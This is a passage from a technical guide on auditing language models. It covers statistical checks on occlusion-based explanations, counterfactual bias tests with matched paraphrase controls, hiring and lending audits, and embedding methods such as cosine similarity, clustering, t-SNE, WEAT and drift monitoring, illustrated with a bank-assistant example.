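Step 4 can find duplicated facts, which leave-one-out misses, because the search will eventually mask both copies together.

### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues tried the method on two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1-8B and the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They allowed 60 seconds per search and up to five explanations per prompt.

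In the first study, the models continued news headlines and a classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right. The researchers picked headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles and looked for words that, when masked, reduced the number of right-leaning articles to 5 in 10 runs. They then collected the 20 words most overrepresented in the explanations, including "Netanyahu" and "lawsuit", and looked for them in headlines not used in the search. On OLMo, the 100 headlines richest in these words produced right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the figure to 31.4%.

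The first of these comparisons is good evidence that the explanations carry over to new prompts. The second is harder to interpret because the experiment had no set of headlines with *other* words replaced by synonyms.

The second study looked at toxic output. OLMo produced it in only 0.6% of runs on the tested prompts, so the researchers used 100 runs per version instead of 10 and a threshold of 5 in 100. One unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs on Llama but only 3 on OLMo. As a possible use of the explanations, the researchers built new prompts from words in them, and 3.0% of the outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the most toxic prompts. They report no significance test for this difference, which is small enough to be due to chance.

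The third study used long story prompts and treated each sentence as a part. One prompt, a mock argument about the right to own dogs, led to stories with an average negative-sentiment score of 0.96. Masking two sentences that each call some interference with dog owners immoral reduced the average score to zero on Llama.

This study did include a comparison with random edits. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Random paraphrasing therefore produced most of the improvement, although the comparison is imperfect because the random choice picked a sentence from the explanation 31.6% of the time.

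### Luck, and the cost of ruling it out

Some of the published explanations look odd. For one headline about TikTok, the word "the" is an explanation for Llama's output and "to" for OLMo's. Function words can affect a model's output, and an underscore in the middle of a headline may itself change it. But with only ten runs, such results could also easily be due to chance.

For a headline about a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, masking "Biden" reduced Llama's right-leaning articles from 8 of 10 to 4 of 10, which counts as an explanation. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.17, so if masking had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one comparison in six. With 20 runs of each version, the same proportional fall, from 16 to 8, would have a p-value of about 0.02.

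The search also makes many comparisons and reports only the ones that succeed. Suppose a 12-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 70% of the time, and masking any single word doesn't change that rate. Each masked version still has a 15% chance of producing 5 or fewer right-leaning articles in 10, so the search would report an average of 1.8 false explanations.

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For the ten-word headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the p-value for a single word would have to be below 0.005. Both models started at 8 in 10:

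| Model | Masked | Right-leaning articles in 10 runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | "Trump" | 0 | 0.0007 |
| OLMo | "Democrat" | 0 | 0.0007 |
| OLMo | "accusation" | 0 | 0.0007 |
| OLMo | "challenges" | 1 | 0.0055 |
| OLMo | "to" | 1 | 0.0055 |
| Llama | "RFK" | 3 | 0.07 |
| Llama | "accusation" and "after" | 3 | 0.07 |

OLMo's first three explanations hold up, and the next two narrowly fail. Neither of Llama's two explanations holds up, even before the correction. Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct, meaning that the masked parts cause the feature, but ten runs are too few to support that claim for many of them.

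The obvious answer is to do more runs, but this requires many generations. One prompt in the toxicity study, "Then, and only then, do we suspect that Hillary might just be", has 12 words. The first phase uses the original and 12 masked versions, so 100 runs of each take 1,300 generations. Testing all 66 pairs would add 6,600. For a contract of 60 clauses, the first phase takes 6,100 summaries, and testing pairs takes up to 177,000 more.

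The bank can avoid most of this work by searching in two rounds. It could run each masked contract ten times, keep the five with the lowest scores, and then run those five and the original prompt 100 times each, for a total of 1,200 summaries. The second round should use only new runs, because the five were selected partly by chance. The original prompt also needs new runs if someone noticed it because it scored unusually high. With log-probabilities, the bank could replace the first round with leave-one-out.

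Sometimes the search finds no explanation, as with the headline "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel", for which all ten of Llama's articles leaned right. Goethals and colleagues point out that an empty result can be informative, since it suggests that the model behaves this way by default. It can also mean that the 60 seconds ran out, so the bank should record which groups of clauses it tested.

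### Testing one attribute

Suppose the customer, Ms Anna Berg, asks whether her summary included the invented fee because she is a woman. The bank changes "Ms Anna Berg" to "Mr Anders Berg" throughout the contract and runs the assistant again. The fee now appears in 44% of summaries instead of 36%. This difference could mean that the assistant treats men and women differently.

But besides the customer's gender, the edit also changed the name, and the new name may be rarer, split into different tokens or be associated with different people. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. Any edit that changes the gender in a text also changes some words, and language models often react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning.

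They therefore compare each edit with a control edit that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Their main demonstration uses 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, excluding those in which the patient's gender matters medically. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped all the gender terms, and 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

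Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias. But the result doesn't hold for every model. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) of about 13 questions out of 919.

The control edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical vignettes to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that flipped rose from 6% when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when it changed 60%. As a control, a heavy paraphrase would hide a real effect of a one-word edit, and a light one would make a long edit look more important than it is.

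To match the sizes of the two edits, they measured the share of tokens the target edit changed, then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the same text until the paraphrase changed a share within half a percentage point of that. In one vignette, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, and so did the control, which replaced a "somewhat intense ache" with a "fairly intense ache". They also tried a simpler control that added an irrelevant sentence before the text, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment.

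Rerunning the unchanged prompt can't replace a control edit, because it shows how much the answers vary by chance but not how much they vary with wording. In one set of comparisons, Yang and colleagues found 14 effects that were larger than the variation between runs, but 12 of them could not be distinguished from the effect of a matched paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, so the control edit may not account for the whole drop from 14 effects to two.

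### Three ways to measure the change

The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes. It is easy to explain, but it treats all flips alike and ignores everything else. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 0.5:

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Does the answer flip? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
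| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The flip rate does not count the change in the first row, where the probability of "no" triples from 0.05 to 0.15, but it does count the change in the third row, where the probability barely moves.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Write *P* for the probabilities before the edit, *Q* for those after it, and *M* for their average:

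JSD = ½ Σₖ *P*(*k*) log₂(*P*(*k*) / *M*(*k*)) + ½ Σₖ *Q*(*k*) log₂(*Q*(*k*) / *M*(*k*))

where *k* runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the two sets are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the first row, *M* is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", the two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, and half of each adds up to 0.021. The analyst computes one divergence for the target edit and one for the control edit in every case, then tests whether the first is larger on average.

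The divergence has no sign, so the first two rows get the same value even though the model moved in opposite directions. A signed regression keeps the direction. It uses the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Write Δᵢ for the log-odds in case *i* after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the control edit, and *dᵢ* for the direction of the swap, with +1 for a change to female and −1 for a change to male:

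Δᵢ = β*dᵢ* + εᵢ

Here ε is whatever the swap doesn't explain. In this simple form, β is the average of *dᵢ*Δᵢ. If the table's first row came from a swap to female and its second from a swap to male, β would be −1.21, because "yes" is less likely for women in both cases. If both rows came from swaps to female, β would be zero.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the Jensen-Shannon divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But computing it requires next-token probabilities, so a bank that gets only text has to count answers over far more runs instead.

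### What remains after the control

Yang and colleagues used these measures to re-examine several earlier findings. Results from MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark, had suggested that language models are more sensitive than doctors to a patient's gender and style of writing. The benchmark has 100 vignettes and three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs resources such as lab tests. Each edit to a vignette swaps the patient's gender, removes it, adds uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adds colourful ones such as exclamations.

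Across two Llama 3.1 models and five measures, there were 120 tests against matched paraphrases. Only 5 were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the smaller model. In that model, the colourful edit changed the answer on whether the patient could manage at home 17 percentage points more often than the control did. This result needs some caution because the style edits often rewrote more than half the text, and many of the controls changed less than that. The gender controls matched closely in 98% of cases, and gender had no significant effect on either model.

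To check that their method did not make every effect vanish, Yang and colleagues also tested edits with a known result. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, far above the control. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answers, as expected.

They also found a bias where they expected one, using Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far too small to attribute to chance. If a model was undecided, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were rarely undecided, so on the larger one the gender swap flipped only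 0.7 percentage points more answers than the control. Someone who audited that model by counting only flips could have concluded that it was practically unbiased.

The evidence for racial effects was weaker. In an earlier study using Q-Pain, a set of 50 vignettes about pain treatment, GPT-2 refused treatment more often to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study and found 5 significant differences among 28 pairs of groups, but in 4 of the 5 a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two effects can both be significant while one is larger or more consistent, so comparing them directly is more persuasive. When Yang and colleagues did this with signed regression on GPT-2 and two Qwen3 models, they found no racial effect distinguishable from that of a matched paraphrase.

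Another of their results shows why direction matters. DiscrimEval is a set of decisions, such as whether to approve a request, with the person's age, race and gender filled in. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

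These tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. If paraphrases raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, their effects largely cancel out, but a change of race that raises them nearly every time shows a preference. Yang and colleagues didn't run the signed regression here because they considered it less suited to comparing every group with a single reference person. The finding is therefore compatible with a consistent preference, and they warn that a null result doesn't mean there is no effect.

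Paraphrases aren't perfectly neutral either. Readers may disagree about whether "fairly intense" is slightly milder or slightly stronger than "somewhat intense". If a control edit does change the meaning, the gender effect has to be larger to be detected, and the test will miss some real effects.

### The case for simpler audits

Someone who is refused a refund loses the money whether the reason was her gender or the wording of a sentence, and she may not care which it was. A simple audit that changes a name in the prompt and counts the flipped decisions will find this harm. Showing that a paraphrase flips just as many decisions helps explain the flips but doesn't make them less harmful. Paired tests also have a long history outside AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how enforcement of US fair-housing law has relied on sending out similar buyers from different groups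 and comparing how sellers and agents treat them.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured both problems in a setting close to the bank's. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote complaints to US financial firms in 36 styles, such as those of a young person with a high-school education or an older person with a degree. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which returns a probability for each option.

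Averaged over 1,000 new complaints, older, better-educated and richer styles did slightly better, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. Style made more difference to individual complaints. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. With GPT-5-mini, 23% of complaints got money in some styles but not in others.

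Priest also measured where the variation in Jev's answers came from, using the share of probability that moves from one option to another:

| What changed | Average share of probability moved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 0.021 |
| Order of the answer options | 0.058 |
| Wording, same type of person | 0.091 |
| Wording, different type of person | 0.092 |

Rewording a complaint changed the output a lot, and changing the type of person who seemed to have written it added almost no further change. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found on MedQA. Priest draws a different conclusion from it, that auditors should report group gaps and individual instability separately because the instability is a problem in its own right.

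The right remedy still depends on the cause. Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gap between education levels by 94% and between social classes by 87%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it did not make individual decisions more stable on either system. A bank that mistook instability for gender bias might remove names from its contracts, and its customers would still get different summaries for no good reason.

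### Recent audits of hiring and lending

Hiring audits differ on the direction of bias. A large 2025 experiment found higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names. Some of the newest audits include more checks and find less bias.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. On a five-point scale, job applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names, a difference too small to be significant.

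As a main control, they gave all four candidates in some sets names from the same group, so any difference between them had to be noise. This control suits names better than a paraphrase does. They also planted artificial disparities to test the analysis, which recovered large ones well but was unreliable for ones as small as those in dispute. For rankings, the result is firm only for hiring, because the tests on lending and emergency care could have missed a penalty of the size that an earlier study reported.

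Two of their other findings complicate audits. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect they measured, or more. When the four applications were identical except for the name, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test for bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed, so the ties may only reflect how similar the applications were. Either way, an audit that shows near-identical applications side by side can't reveal a preference. The researchers got usable rankings only by varying the applications' quality as well as the names.

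Vohra and Ravikiran also caught their own mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones because the scheduling had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias by name in four models across 210 résumés, even for names associated with Indian castes. The study compared the effect of changing names with the effects of changing qualifications, which should affect the result, and the order of candidates, which should not. Scores generally followed qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. When a model compared two résumés directly, their order significantly affected which one it chose.

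*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models prefer résumé summaries they wrote themselves, first with summaries written from scratch and then with human summaries the model had only polished. The preference was weaker in the second version but persisted for most models. Repeating a test with a second editing method makes it less likely that the result depends on one accident of wording, but it doesn't replace a control.

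*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on income, credit score and loan but differed in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white Americans. The description of these pairs mentions no control edit. The study did use 15 names for each group, which offers some protection when results are averaged by group, because the quirks of individual names partly cancel out. In a count of flipped decisions, every quirk adds to the total.

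### A protocol for the bank

To answer Ms Berg's question, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the plan first.** Name the attribute, the feature of the output, the expected direction and the smallest difference that would matter. Here these are the customer's gender, a stated early repayment fee, more fees for women, and perhaps six percentage points.
2. **Make the edit complete.** *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) lists what has to change with a person's gender: pronouns, gendered nouns, titles, first names, and names inside e-mail addresses. A contract in which Mr Anders Berg still writes from Anna's address tests how the model handles a contradiction.
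3. **Make control edits of the same size.** For a name, use another name of the same gender, such as Ms Ellen Berg. For a phrase, use a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. Prepare several of each, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name.
4. **Check the edits for changed facts.** Two language models that checked Priest's rewrites flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them as changing something that could affect the decision, despite the instruction to keep every fact. For short edits, a person can compare the versions line by line.
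5. **Include an edit that should matter.** Deleting the late-payment clause ought to lower the rate of invented fees. If it doesn't, the finding that gender has no effect tells the bank very little.
6. **Run enough summaries.** Telling a rate of 36% from one of 30% takes about 960 runs of each version for an 80% chance of success. Use the same model version and settings throughout, and mix the versions together so that a change at the provider affects all of them equally.
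7. **Compare the gender edit with the control edit directly.** Where log-probabilities are available, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the amount of change and signed regression for its direction. Otherwise compare the rates. Correct for the number of attributes tested.
8. **Report the instability as well.** State how much the rate moved under the control edits, whatever the answer about gender.

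Suppose the bank runs 1,000 summaries of each version of Ms Berg's contract, with these invented results:

| Version | Summaries that state the fee |
|---|---|
| Original, Ms Anna Berg | 36% |
| Gender changed, Mr Anders Berg | 44% |
| Name changed only, averaged over several women's names | 43% |
| Original without the late-payment clause | 5% |

The bank could then write: "Changing the customer's gender raised the rate of the invented fee by 8 percentage points, but changing only her first name raised it by 7. The 1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 5, so we found no effect of gender beyond that of a new name. Removing the late-payment clause lowered the rate by 31 points." These results apply to one contract. To find out whether its assistant treats men and women differently in general, the bank has to repeat the comparison on several hundred contracts. In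 any case, it should fix the fault that makes the rate change by 7 points with the customer's first name.

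## Analysis of embeddings

The bank's assistant writes thousands of summaries a month, and explaining one invented fee can take a thousand runs on a single contract. Embedding analysis can examine all the summaries at once. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares the vectors to find similar texts, groups of related failures, or changes from one month to the next. An analyst with access to a model's internals can also find out what information they contain about a passage. These methods reveal patterns, but finding the cause of a pattern usually takes a further experiment.

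### Where the vectors come from

The analyst can take vectors from three places, and they answer different questions.

Input token embeddings, the fixed lists that a language model starts from, can show which words the model starts out treating as related, but nothing about a particular clause. (Gradient attribution measures sensitivity at these embeddings, which is a different use of them.)

Hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at layers after the input embedding, show how the model represents a particular passage. The analyst should record the layer and the position in the text, because a result at layer 10 may not hold at layer 30.

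A separate embedding model turns a whole sentence or document into one vector. The bank can use it on anything its assistant reads or writes, even if the assistant returns only text. But the vectors show how the embedding model represents the text, not how the assistant does. If the late-payment and early-repayment clauses are close together in the embedding model, the assistant's internal representations of them may still be far apart.

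### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

The simplest procedure is to embed every text, measure how similar each one is to a text of interest, and read the closest matches. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

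After the first complaint, the bank could embed every sentence of its last 20,000 summaries and retrieve the 200 closest to "There is an early repayment fee of 23 euros". The search would also find "Paying the loan off early costs 23 euros", which a keyword search might miss. Someone still has to read the results, because "There is no early repayment fee" may be just as close.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to list the training documents that a model represents as most similar to an output. This similarity doesn't show that the documents influenced the output, and the paper doesn't claim that they did. Showing influence would require estimating how the model would behave if it had trained without them.

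A cosine of 0.9 also has no fixed meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that recommend items such as films. These models learn one vector per user and one per film, and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. Suppose that someone multiplies the first number in every film's vector by ten and divides the first number in every user's vector by ten. With invented numbers:

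| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Film B | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| A user | (2, 3) | (0.2, 3) |
| Predicted interest in A | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted interest in B | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.71 | 0.995 |

Every prediction stays the same, but the two films go from moderately similar to almost identical. Some common training methods don't favor either version. In one case that Steck and colleagues worked out, an equally valid rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero.

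Other training methods penalise the size of each set of vectors separately, which removes this freedom. The resulting similarities may not match meaning any better, though. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If every vector must have length 1 during training, nobody can stretch one coordinate tenfold, and the ambiguity disappears. The original paper also suggests training on cosine similarity directly. Shortening the vectors after training doesn't undo a bad scaling, though, because the cosine stays the same. For example, (10, 1) and (10, 0) still have a cosine of 0.995 after both are shortened to length 1. *Semantics at an Angle* (2025) reports that OpenAI's and Google's embedding models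 returned vectors of length 1 as of April 2025, while many others did not. The bank can't infer from the length alone how a provider trained its model, so it should test the model on a few dozen pairs of its own clauses that people have already judged similar or different.

### A few dominant dimensions

Hidden states often have a few dimensions with much larger values than the rest. Suppose a late-payment clause has the vector (50, 3, 1) and a soup recipe has (50, −3, −1). Their cosine is 0.99, almost entirely because of the 50s. If 50 is the average of the first dimension over all texts, subtracting it leaves (0, 3, 1) and (0, −3, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

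Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in four language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. The paper also measured how much the models' predictions changed when one dimension at a time was set to zero. The dimensions that dominated the similarity had little effect on the predictions. Standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the similarities closer to human judgments.

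More recent evidence shows when this correction matters. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models by how well each measure ranked pairs of sentences with known labels. On the ten models whose variance was well spread over the dimensions, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. On the other nine, whose variance was less evenly spread, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055. A measure that compares only the order of the numbers in two vectors achieved nearly all of that gain.

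An analyst can tell the two groups apart by computing how much of the total variance comes from the dimension with the largest variance. Parupudi used 1% as the dividing line. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an even share would be about 0.02%. Most models built to produce embeddings were below 1%, so the bank can usually use cosine with a separate embedding model. Ordinary language models were usually above it, as Qwen2.5-7B was, so an analyst should run this check before comparing hidden states.

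### Similarity is a poor substitute for attribution

Scoring the clauses by their similarity to the summary's sentence about the fee takes little compute, works with any assistant, and produces a ranking that looks like an attribution. In the bank's case, it would probably put clause 9, "Early repayment", first, because that clause and the sentence are about the same subject. The assistant gave the same wrong answer when the bank asked it to explain itself. The late-payment clause, which led to the error, would rank lower.

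*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) identifies the general problem that relevance to the question distorts the comparison. A passage and an answer that are both relevant will resemble each other whether or not the model used the passage.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, measured how large the difference is. They ranked sources by the similarity of their OpenAI text embeddings to the response, by the similarity of the model's own hidden states, and with ContextCite, which fits a simple model to random deletions. For news summaries, they removed the top-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. They also gave the model a long list of random keys and values, asked for the value of one key, and checked whether each method found the right entry. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

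| Ranking method | Fall in log-probability | Right entry found |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.46 | 58% |
| Hidden states | 0.72 | 91% |
| ContextCite, 64 random deletions | 1.38 | 100% |

The first test favours ContextCite, which is fitted to nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The second test doesn't favour ContextCite, and a plain text search would score 100% on it. Random strings have little meaning for an embedding to capture, and embeddings may work poorly on account numbers and fees in contracts for a similar reason.

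Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT, their set of shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out scores, with a small sentence-embedding model. On three question-answering datasets, the embeddings never offered a better trade-off between speed and agreement with the true scores. Some versions of AttriBoT took less computing time than the embeddings, which removes the main argument for using embedding similarity when log-probabilities are available.

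Checking whether a passage supports a claim is a stricter comparison of meaning than embedding similarity, but it also fails to show whether the model used the passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, such as a year, throughout the passages they gave a model, then asked the same question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. A second model, which judged whether the passages supported each claim, was no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from memory. Leave-one-out did only a little better, as expected, because removing a passage has little effect when the model already knows the fact.

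### Clustering and gaps in testing

Similarity is more useful for organising a large collection. Suppose the bank has 300 test prompts and wants to know whether they cover what customers ask for.

1. Embed the test prompts and 10,000 real requests with the same model.
2. Group the vectors. The common k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
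3. Read 20 or so texts from each group and give it a name.
4. Count the real requests, tests and failures in each group.

With invented results:

| Cluster | Real requests | Test prompts | Failures in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard personal loans | 6,000 | 240 | 6 |
| Car loans | 2,500 | 50 | 2 |
| Loans with a payment break | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Contracts in two languages | 500 | 0 | unknown |

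The bank has never tested contracts in two languages, which make up 5% of its requests. Standard loans have the most failures only because they have the most tests. Three of the ten tests on loans with a payment break failed. Ten tests are too few for a reliable failure rate, but this result is a good reason to write more.

Embeddings have an advantage here over methods that explain one output at a time. Deleting each of 60 clauses in turn from 20,000 contracts would take 1.2 million runs of the assistant, while embedding 20,000 summaries takes 20,000 runs of a much smaller model. Suppose the bank then finds that most of the summaries with an invented fee fall into one cluster, and that their contracts all use a template that puts the late-payment charge under the heading "Repayment". An occlusion test on Ms Berg's contract could have identified the clause, but it could not have shown that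 other templates cause no trouble. The bank can now move the charge in that template and run the assistant again to see whether the invented fee disappears.

However, failures in the same cluster do not necessarily share a cause. The embedding model may group texts by language, length or product, and put failures with the same cause in different clusters. K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the texts are evenly spread. *DRtool* (2025) calls the results of classical clustering on high-dimensional data "specious at best", because distances in such data are noisy and inconsistent.

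One check is the silhouette score. For each text, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A text with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6 and clearly belongs in its cluster. A text with *a* = 4.8 and *b* = 5 scores 0.04 and fits the other cluster almost as well. The analyst should average the scores over all texts, then repeat the clustering with different starting centres and another embedding model. A gap in testing that appears in every run is probably real.

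### Two-dimensional maps

Analysts often plot embeddings in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. Each text's coordinates are its positions along these two directions. The plot omits variation in all other directions, so the analyst should report how much of the total variance the two capture.

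t-SNE and UMAP don't project the vectors this way. They arrange the dots so that texts with similar vectors stay neighbours, which often produces neat islands. For each text *i*, t-SNE turns its distances *d* to the other texts into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of text *i* extends. The method then looks for positions on the map that give similar shares.

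Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point to a consequence of this formula. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which cancels out. The shares don't change, and neither does the map. Suppose two groups of texts have squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them:

| | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score | t-SNE map |
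|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | Two islands |
| 100 added to every squared distance | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 | The same two islands |

In the second case, the groups on the map barely exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that any well-clustered t-SNE map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also built a dataset with weak clusters whose map matches that of real measurements from 2,638 cells.

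Adding a single point at the centre of the data can make two real clusters vanish from a t-SNE map. t-SNE also can't show extreme outliers far from everything else, and it often places them inside a cluster. A bank looking for unusual failures might therefore miss a nonsensical summary because it appears in the middle of an ordinary group.

t-SNE and UMAP maps don't preserve the distances between clusters, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret them. If "car loans" is next to "personal loans" and far from "mortgages" on a map, the bank can't conclude that car loans are more like personal loans than mortgages. The same review rates t-SNE and UMAP as better than PCA for spotting clusters, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters that are well separated. A map is therefore a reasonable way to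 find groups worth reading, as long as the analyst computes silhouette scores and distances from the original vectors.

### Association tests for bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, measures whether one set of words is closer than another to words for a social group. The analyst chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as women's and men's names. Each target word *w* gets a score:

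*s*(*w*) = average cosine with *A* − average cosine with *B*

The effect size is the average score for *X* minus the average for *Y*, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. With invented cosines:

| Target word | With women's names | With men's names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fee" (*X*) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| "penalty" (*X*) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| "refund" (*Y*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
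| "discount" (*Y*) | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The averages are 0.08 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the effect size is about 1.6. It would still be 1.6 if every score were a tenth as big, so a large effect size doesn't mean that the differences between scores are large. To test significance, the analyst reassigns the words to *X* and *Y* in every possible way and counts how often the gap between the averages is at least as wide as the original. Four words allow only six assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

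The dominant dimensions described above can distort the cosines in this test. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors first, which gives every direction the same variance.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the test to 20 job postings with "agentic" wording and 20 with "communal" wording. The agentic postings were closer to words for men, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study also tested chat models for bias in recruitment, but the vectors came from two separate embedding models, so the paper treats the associations as indirect evidence that doesn't establish what caused the chat models' behaviour.

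Even vectors from the right model wouldn't show whether the bank's summaries differ between Ms Berg and Mr Berg. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that association measures can disagree, and that scores can change while a model's decisions stay the same. A model may associate women with fees and still write the same summaries for both customers. The bank can use an association test to choose which attributes to try first in counterfactual prompts, but it needs to run those prompts to find out whether its summaries differ.

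### Monitoring drift

A bank that tested its assistant in January may want to know whether its customers are asking for something different by June. It can embed the requests from both months and compare the two sets of vectors with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within January + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. If both months had the same mix of requests, the result would be close to zero. To find out whether 0.12 is large, the analyst pools the requests from both months, splits them at random into two groups a thousand times, and recomputes the figure for each split. The shift is significant at the 1% level if fewer than ten of the random splits give 0.12 or more.

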